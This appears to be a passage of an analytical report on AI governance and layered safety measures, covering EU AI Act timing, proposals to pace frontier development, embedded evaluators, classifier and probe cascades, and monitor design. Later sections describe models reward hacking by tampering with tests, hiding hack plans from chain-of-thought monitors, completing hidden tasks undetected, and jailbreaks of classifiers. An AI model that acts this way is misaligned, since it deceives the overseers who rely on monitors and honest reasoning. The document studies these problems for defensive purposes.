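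The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing that the high-risk rules apply only some months after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a fixed last date in case they never were. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states dropped that condition and agreed on fixed dates alone. Under their agreement, the rules would apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

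The fixed dates reduce companies' incentive to delay the standards. Company employees do much of the work on standards committees, and their employers would gain from being slow if a late standard automatically postponed the law. However, the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are poor. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but someone would still have to solve the technical problems.

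A missing standard can make a rule stricter. The maker of a biometric identification system may certify its own system if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If neither these standards nor common specifications exist, it must use an independent certifier. So the delay in the measurements postponed the rules for hiring software, but would have made those for biometrics stricter.

The EU took a quicker route for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in under a year, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it covers began. Until harmonised standards exist, developers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide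 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code was finished quickly partly because it left the hardest part to the companies. Its safety chapter names the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and generally calls for outside evaluators to take part. But each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission can question those choices, but it can't hold two developers to the same numerical limit because no common limit exists.

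### The request for pacing tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories at the start, and Willison quoted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

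The signatories of an open letter from frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not call for a slowdown now. The letter is useful evidence that these tools are missing, because the signatories would know if they existed. It is weaker evidence about which tools matter, because its wording was careful and rather vague.

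### What Amodei's proposals presuppose

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. A sequel at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) sets out what each of the law's five parts would require. All five depend on technical capacities, some of which nobody has yet.

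| Proposal | Capacity it presupposes | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Forecasts of what a model will be able to do before it exists | Partly: assessors have more practice with trained models |
| Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and internal training | Tests that predict behaviour in real use, and a pass mark | Tests exist, but no agreed pass mark |
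| Evaluators inside the companies | Expert staff, and rules on what they may see and report | Small teams are at work without common rules |
| A wait before a significantly more capable model helps to improve the next one | A test for "significantly more capable", and a record of what staff use the model for | Partly: outsiders have no routine way to check internal use |
| Thresholds that block models whose safety and security haven't kept pace with their capabilities | A way to compare gains in safety with gains in capability | No accepted measure of safety |

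The testing proposal has all the weaknesses of evaluations, including models that behave well because they recognise a test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If that continues, a pass mark that is right when Congress votes on it could be out of date by the time an agency enforces it.

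It is hard to decide what the waiting period covers, even though it looks like the easiest proposal to enforce because anyone can count days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but staff can still use it for safety and security work. A verifier would therefore have to sort research projects by purpose, and some projects serve both purposes. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning makes the model both safer and more capable.

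The length of the wait is also disputed. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost indescribably inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. On that assumption, 14-day waits would add a total of 84 days, while the legally required waits would add 12 to 18 months. Nobody can say how much time safety research needs, so the figures on both sides are guesses.

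The last proposal depends the most on measurement. Capability has at least some candidate measures. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. No comparable measure exists for safety. If a new model is 20% more capable on some scale, a regulator would have to define a matching improvement in alignment or security, but researchers who agree that a model has become safer often can't say by how much.

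OpenAI's leaders similarly want labs to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). This request also assumes agreement on what would count as proof.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a model for a short time before its release. OpenAI has let outside groups apply their own methods to early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch training, follow decisions and question staff. Such an evaluator supplies the fourth link, a verifier with access, which the September essay presented as the key step for checking any promise to slow down.

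Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports in InternetUA that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

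The value of METR's right to publish depends on how Anthropic uses its power to redact. In an early example, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it had announced for the embedded team. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers couldn't check most of its reasoning.

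Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Access let METR see the evidence but left the problem of measurement unsolved. In EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

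Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Anthropic published its terms a month later, and their ban on vetoes answers part of the complaint. But unlike a bank, which can't ask its regulator's examiners to leave, Anthropic has no legal obligation to let METR stay.

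Funding for this work is growing quickly. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. If AI companies pay their own evaluators, more funding may lead to more tests but make the evaluators less independent.

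Evaluators with deep access also become a new target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator who holds several companies' secrets needs protection as good as theirs, so better security makes outside verification more valuable.

### The capture objection

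David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that cement their market position and block new competitors. Some people who favor regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

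Some features of the plan count against the accusation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small firms would be exempt. Incumbents who want protection usually ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits. Amodei opposes both in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says states should be free to go further in most areas, and complying with the new law should not shield a company from liability.

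The accusation is stronger in the case of a company about to reach the frontier, which would suddenly have to pay for audits, resident evaluators and waiting periods that its established rivals had helped to design and could more easily afford. A capable regulator could keep those costs in proportion to the danger. A regulator without its own tests and staff would have to ask the largest companies what is feasible, because only they would know. Public investment in measurement is therefore a partial defence against capture, and people who distrust Anthropic's motives have more reason to support it.

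### Who pays the safety tax

Governance and much technical work depend on each other. The safety tax is the money, speed or performance a company gives up to make a system safe, and a company that does this alone may fall behind one that doesn't.

Suppose two companies can each adopt a monitoring method that costs $10 million a year. Each adoption makes an industry-wide disaster less likely and saves both companies $8 million in expected losses. A company that adopts the method loses a net $2 million, whatever its rival does, so neither adopts it. If both did, each would be $6 million better off. A rule that forced both to adopt it would fix this, and so would a public grant of slightly more than $2 million each. The grant only has to cover what the company doesn't get back, which may be far less than the full cost.

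An expensive safety method may go unused without such a rule or grant. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem with slowing down, where a lab that acts alone would lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic's two waiting periods give a rough idea of the size of the problem. The company volunteered to wait 14 days but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for everyone, so its voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what it says it would accept if its rivals were bound too.

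Some evidence suggests that the tax is lower than companies fear. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff from capability teams to safety work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, by about 8% in early trading according to Parekh. Investors may have concluded that caution costs little, but they may also have thought that Anthropic would do well under the rules it was proposing, as the critics allege, and one morning's trading isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

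Amodei describes another way for burdensome practices to spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that job candidates can see and care about. It is harder to recruit with a method that slows a model by a tenth and that only specialists understand. Amodei still wants a law despite this pressure from recruits.

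### Rules that need less measurement

Governments can act before technical standards are mature. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. Officials used the comparison with an earlier model as the threshold. This was fast, and it suggests that political will can sometimes substitute for measurement. But the companies had little way of knowing in advance what level of capability would trigger restrictions, or what they could do to have them lifted.

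Disclosure laws also require less measurement. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but lets them choose the thresholds. An official can check that a framework exists without being able to measure the risk it describes. How much the law achieves will depend on details the state is still settling, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

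Liability postpones measurement until after the harm, when a court can examine what happened. Its weakness is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. Even a perfect court would therefore make it bear only a twentieth of the risk. Proving who caused the disaster would also be hard. Amodei rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety and wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

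Limits on computing power are the easiest to measure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a number that a developer can estimate before training starts. But a model's danger depends on its capabilities, which this number doesn't directly measure. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at the EU's limit with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, well below the limit. A regulator can lower the limit, but it has to measure capability to know how far.

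These simpler tools are all blunt. A cap on computing power requires counting chips, and it treats careful and reckless developers alike. A rule that lets safe models through and stops dangerous ones needs a test that can tell them apart. The more selective a rule is meant to be, the more it depends on measurement. Carlsmith's capability restraint needs relatively little measurement if it means stopping everyone, but if it means stopping until a system is demonstrably safe, it needs nearly all the items still missing from the right-hand column of the table above. A funder who thinks only a blunt halt is politically realistic therefore has less reason to fund safety measurement and more reason to fund ways to detect hidden data centres.

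## What each added safeguard contributes in a layered system

A company that sells access to a capable model has to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones on every request. No single safeguard does this well enough, so developers use several. How much each one adds depends on the information it receives and on the rule that combines the safeguards' outputs into one decision.

### One developer's safeguards against misuse

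In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone, and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, where the same skill can serve a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes how it handles cybersecurity requests:

1. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
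2. A classifier, in this case a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges, examines the escalated traffic. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.
3. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach as defence in depth and acknowledges that no part of it is a perfect defence alone. The final layer is a set of access rules, which let life scientists who pass Anthropic's checks use Mythos with looser biology safeguards. The company planned a similar route for security professionals.

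Google's arrangement is much the same. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training, safeguards that act while the model answers, monitoring after launch, enforcement against users' accounts, and a trusted access programme. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, describes three real-time checks. One analyses the request and the conversation around it, another uses internal components to catch inputs that only seem harmless, and a third follows the model's reasoning and can end the conversation.

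Fable's extra classifiers target a few high-risk fields, so protection against most other harmful requests depends much more on the model's own training. That training doesn't improve with every release. According to the system card, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although safety instructions on Anthropic's own chat site helped. Assuming that every dangerous request has to get past all five layers would overestimate the protection.

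### Two lines of defence against misalignment

Misuse safeguards are designed for cases where the user is the adversary. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) also covers cases where the model is the adversary, and proposes two lines of defence.

The first line of defence is to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals. Developers find ways to supervise the model well on work that people struggle to judge, use that supervision to improve it, and work out which situations the training must cover for the good behaviour to last. The second line is meant to prevent severe harm if the first fails. Developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, an idea borrowed from computer security, so they limit what it can access and monitor what it does. The scheme uses interpretability to strengthen other safeguards, not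 as a separate line of defence.

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan for the second line of defence. It still treats alignment as the primary defence, but adds trusted AI supervisors that review an agent's reasoning and actions. Under the plan, monitoring must be stronger for models that are better at evading detection or can do more harm. Google had used a prototype to review a million coding tasks, and most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than adversarial intent. Google has since trained Gemini 4 Argon to respect the boundaries of the system it works in, and Punto Informatico reports that a live monitor can block the model's violations before they happen.

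Alignment and monitoring are redundant layers, so better alignment leaves monitoring with less to catch. The steps within monitoring, however, depend on each other. Shah and Flynn measure coverage (the share of traffic monitored), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour caught) and time to response. Suppose coverage is 90%, recall is 80% and the response comes soon enough half the time. The system then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of harmful actions. Faster response would help more here than extra coverage, since monitoring all traffic would raise the total to only 40%, while responding in time three times out of four would raise it to 54%.

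### Either detector or both

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The developer can block a request when either detector flags it or only when both do.

Two detectors that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors, can be combined in two ways. If a flag from either one blocks a request, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, but wrongful blocks rise to 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% of harmless requests. If blocking requires both flags, wrongful blocks fall to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, but the share of harmful requests missed rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

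Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so small differences in the false positive rate matter. The table is based on a hypothetical 100 harmful requests among 10 million harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10 | 100,000 |
| Block if either flags | 1 | 199,000 |
| Block only if both flag | 19 | 1,000 |

Letting the second detector block requests too stops nine more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 99,000 more harmless ones, or 11,000 for each harmful request stopped. That is acceptable if the harmful requests are serious attempts to build a biological weapon, but far too many if they are requests for crude poems.

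The rule also determines whether the detectors are complements or substitutes. Suppose an engineer halves the first detector's miss rate from 10% to 5%, so that on its own it catches another 5% of harmful requests. Under the either-flags rule, this adds only half a percentage point to the system's catch rate because the second detector already caught most of those requests, so the two are substitutes. Under the both-flag rule, the same improvement adds 4.5 points, but it would add only 2.5 if the second detector missed half of all harmful requests. The detectors are complements under this rule because a better second detector makes improving the first more valuable.

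The same two detectors can be complements in catching harm but substitutes in avoiding wrongful blocks. Under the both-flag rule, their wrongful-flag rates multiply, so once one detector rarely errs, making the other more precise prevents very few additional wrongful blocks.

### A cheap screen and a costly check

With the numbers above, the both-flag rule looks like a poor way to guard against anything serious, since it misses nearly twice as many cases as a single detector. It works much better when the first detector uses few resources to screen everything and errs heavily towards flagging, while the second uses more resources to check only what the first flags.

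Suppose the screen misses just 1% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones, and the check is one of the detectors from before. Together they miss 10.9% of harmful requests and wrongly block 0.05% of harmless ones. The check alone would have missed 10% and wrongly blocked 1%. Adding the screen therefore increases misses by less than a percentage point, cuts wrongful blocks by a factor of 20, and lets the developer run the expensive check on only about a twentieth of the traffic.

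The developer can then give up some of that reduction in wrongful blocks to catch more attacks by making the check stricter. If the check flagged 10% of the harmless requests that reach it, the pair would still wrongly block only 0.5% of all harmless requests, half the original rate. Comparisons between detectors therefore mean little unless both wrongly block harmless requests at the same rate.

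The stages are complements for catching harm, because the check never sees a request that the screen let pass. (The arithmetic is a little generous, since harmless requests that look suspicious to one detector will often look suspicious to the other.)

### What the classifiers achieved and cost

Anthropic trained its first constitutional classifiers on data generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. One classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in tests, the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones.

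A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared that design with three successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They paid people to attack each system and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
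|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier as screen, larger one as check | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe as screen, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first improvement came from replacing two layers, an input classifier and an output classifier, with a single classifier that saw the whole exchange. A classifier that sees only the question or only the answer can miss harm that is clear from the two together. The single classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the pair and refused about half as much real traffic. It used 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read the outputs. Cunningham and colleagues note that they could have kept the output classifier as an additional layer,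 but they chose the simpler design.

The next step cut the compute required by a factor of 5.4. Updating the larger classifier and improving the engineering reduced it threefold, and the rest of the change, including the two-stage arrangement, reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8.

The probe saved more compute than the third system's screen. Suppose one run of the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute. In the third system, the screen used a third of a unit to read all traffic and sent about 10% to the larger classifier, for an average of 0.43 units. The probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute, and it escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The average falls to 0.055 units, which matches the measured saving of roughly eightfold.

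The evidence that the final system is also more secure is much weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while the third system's rate would have produced 1.7 on average, so the result is about what we would expect if security hadn't changed. The three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which is better evidence of progress since 2025. But the systems protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments along the way. Experts outside the paid programme also found ways to defeat the third system across all the questions, though this took substantial effort.

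The final system refuses 0.05% of traffic, slightly more than the two before it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, which came from a different traffic sample. When the team rebuilt and measured the older design, it refused 0.073%. All these rates include correct refusals, so the rates of wrongful refusal are somewhat lower.

### Probes and classifiers together

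Cunningham and colleagues also directly tested whether a probe adds anything to a classifier. They used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not used to train the classifiers, and adjusted every detector to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of ordinary conversations. The probe alone beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. It also beat averaging the two classifiers' scores, which takes more compute.

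The likely explanation is that the probe uses different evidence. Both classifiers read the text, while the probe reads the protected model's activations. The larger classifier's rankings of the attacks agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. The researchers chose the weights in each average to do best on the test data, which slightly overstates the combinations' performance, but a plain average of probe and classifier did nearly as well.

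A third rule is to average the safeguards' scores, which falls between blocking a request when either flags it and blocking only when both do. In the final system, a request reaches the classifier only if the probe's score is high enough, so the classifier can't catch an attack that the probe rates as harmless. The system then blocks the request if 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's exceeds a threshold. A high score from one can therefore outweigh a somewhat low score from the other.

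Google researchers studied a similar arrangement in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their cascade has a probe at the first level and, at the second, a language model prompted to act as a classifier, which uses more compute than the probe. They found that the combination was accurate and used little compute.

### The price of caution

Refusal rates depend on where the developer sets the boundary, so even rates well below 1% don't show that wrongful blocks are a solved problem. Anthropic set a very cautious boundary for Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, rather than hold it back for weeks or months while the classifier improved.

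Sending blocked requests to a weaker model doesn't catch attacks itself, but it makes wrongful blocks more tolerable, so the developer can use a stricter classifier. If the weaker model's answer is 80% as useful, a wrongly blocked user loses only a fifth of what they would lose from a flat refusal, and the developer can wrongly block five times as many requests for the same total loss to users. Vetted access has a similar effect, because a classifier can be stricter with the public if legitimate experts have another way in.

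Users still noticed these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. In biology, Anthropic addressed the problem by improving its existing classifier. Over several weeks, it rewrote the constitution with help from outside experts, described the benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, and the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

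Tightening a classifier can make it flag more harmless requests. After a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was reported in June, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had found that many weaker models could do everything the report demonstrated. Attackers could therefore probably have caused most of the same harm with other tools, though the change may have been worth making to settle a dispute with the US government.

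### Where the next unit of effort belongs

Each extra detector that blocks requests catches fewer harmful ones than the detector before it, but wrongly blocks almost as many harmless ones. In the earlier example, the second detector stopped one harmful request for every 11,000 harmless ones it blocked. A third detector of the same quality would stop an average of 0.9 of the one harmful request that remained and block another 98,000 harmless ones, or about 109,000 for each harmful request stopped. If it caught only a fifth of what the others missed, because it analyzed the same text in much the same way, it would block around 490,000 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped.

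An extra layer can still be the best addition if it provides new evidence using little compute. The probe did both, and the developer used it to decide when to run the more compute-intensive check instead of letting it block anything on its own. A new layer is also worth adding if it catches what existing layers miss. For example, retrospective analysis can find misuse spread over many innocent-looking conversations.

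Developers can check whether an expert with the same information as an existing layer would have caught the attacks that got through. If so, that layer needs better training. If the information was missing, the developer can give the layer more context, as Anthropic did when it replaced two classifiers with one, or add a layer that has different information. Improving an existing layer also makes sense when wrongful blocks are the main complaint, or when that layer is a weak step in a chain.

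Existing layers also need work to stay as effective when models improve. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports on tests in which a model tries to finish a hidden task without a monitor noticing. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded up to 15% of the time against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since moved to a stronger monitor based on Opus 4.8, against which Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9% of the time with extended reasoning and 22% without it. At most, the better monitor roughly offset the better model. If Anthropic had spent its whole budget on new layers, the old monitor would have been used against Mythos 5.1.

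## When one safety measure weakens another

Redundant layers are substitutes, but adding one normally still lowers the risk. It can raise the risk if it makes an existing layer fail more often. Suppose the old layer fails with probability p1 on its own and p1′ once the new layer is added, and the new layer fails with probability p2. If the failures are otherwise independent, the system is worse off when p1′ · p2 > p1, that is, when the new layer multiplies the old one's failure rate by more than 1/p2. A new layer that misses a fifth of attacks does net harm only if it makes the old layer fail more than five times as often, but for one that misses half, the threshold is only twice as often. Weak safeguards, which are often the cheapest to add, are therefore the most likely to increase the risk.

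### Training against a warning signal

Developers grade models automatically during much of their training, and a model can sometimes get a good grade without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Plans to do this often appear in a model's visible reasoning, where a monitor can catch them. Developers may be tempted to also cut the model's reward whenever the monitor flags its reasoning.

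Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task scores 4 points on average and a hack scores 10. The developer deducts 8 points if the model's reasoning mentions the hack. Hacking openly now scores only 2, so honest work beats it as the developer intended, but hacking without mentioning it still scores 10. Training pushes the model towards whichever behaviour scores highest among those it tries, so the outcome depends largely on how easily it can hack without writing down the plan.

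Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in a 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had an older model, GPT-4o, monitor a stronger one during training on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of certain hacks when it could read the stronger model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. When they added the monitor's verdict to the reward, light pressure improved behaviour somewhat. Under heavier pressure, the model kept hacking at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning. They advised developers not to apply this pressure to the reasoning, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result.

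Google later made the same mistake by accident. In a small training run, a penalty intended for reward hacking also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards for the Gemini 4 Argon safety report. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
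| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A team that counted only the terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The penalty would have reduced unmentioned hacks only if it had cut total hacking by more than two thirds.

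The 26% rise is weak evidence against the penalty, since models may hack more as training goes on even without it. The fall in how often the reasoning mentioned hacking is better evidence, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning. The penalty badly weakened this signal but didn't destroy it, as the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of hacks at the end of the affected run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

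A model's written reasoning was an incomplete signal to begin with. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

The standard reply is to use some signals for training and keep others for checking. A developer can, for example, penalise bad outputs and read the reasoning without training on it. The developer then gives up the modest gains that Baker and colleagues saw under light pressure, and the reasoning still isn't fully isolated from training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that penalising outputs alone can still teach a model to hide things in its reasoning. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking answers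 may generalise the habit to its reasoning. Training also rewards innocent-looking reasoning, because such reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers.

People can also reintroduce the pressure when they choose between models. If a team trains ten versions of a model and releases the one the monitor flags least often, it has selected partly for good behaviour and partly for bad behaviour that the monitor misses. This pressure is much weaker than penalising the model at every training step, but a monitor that has guided many such choices is no longer a fully independent check.

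Developers who rely on a model's visible reasoning also need to know how well the model can control it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its visible reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

### Interference inside one model

Two measures can also conflict because both alter the same model. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences against one risk change a model's exposure to others, mostly in classifiers. Some of the trade-offs they report are:

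- Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately distorted inputs, makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It also tends to widen gaps in accuracy between groups.
- Differential privacy adds noise during training to hide individual records. It can leave those records closer to the line between two classes, so that a smaller distortion is enough to fool the model. One study found the opposite under some settings.
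- Explanations of a model's decisions can help people find bias in it. They also help a thief build a copy of the model with fewer queries.

The three authors suspect that most such effects come from overfitting and memorisation of training data. A defence that makes a model memorise more will help any attack that exploits memorisation. The authors used this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments supported both predictions. The idea is less useful for forecasting in general, because several factors often suggest different outcomes and an expert has to decide which dominates.

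The same problem arises in a more practical form with language models, since developers may alter a finished model many times. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied three kinds of alteration. Knowledge editing changes particular facts, unlearning suppresses unwanted knowledge (here, hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity), and compression makes the model cheaper to run by deleting some of its weights or storing them less precisely. The researchers applied ten methods in pairs, in both orders, and tested 417 combinations in total, mainly on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B.

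Compression caused most of the problems. It damaged earlier edits, and unlearning generally worked worse on a compressed model. Whether unlearning came before or after compression changed the model's accuracy on hazardous questions by 18 percentage points with a compression method called GPTQ, and by 1 point with another, AWQ. Editing and unlearning mostly combined well, except with one crude unlearning method.

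A general-knowledge test would have missed some of these conflicts. Applying one editing method and one compression method in either order gave the same score on such a test, but the success rate of the edits differed by 24 points between the two orders. A team that compresses a model to save money might not think to repeat its safety tests afterward.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, looked at cases where both alterations are protective. They took two methods each for safety (refusing harmful requests), privacy (forgetting particular data) and fairness (reducing stereotypes), and applied them in sequence to six open-weight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how much of the first defence's gain the second one reversed:

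(risk after both − risk after the first) ÷ (original risk − risk after the first)

A value of 1 means the second defence wiped out the first one's gain, and a negative value means it added to that gain. They counted a sequence as a conflict if the second defence reduced its own target risk while the earlier risk rose even slightly. By that standard, 57 of the 144 sequences conflicted. Their full results also show how many of these conflicts were large.

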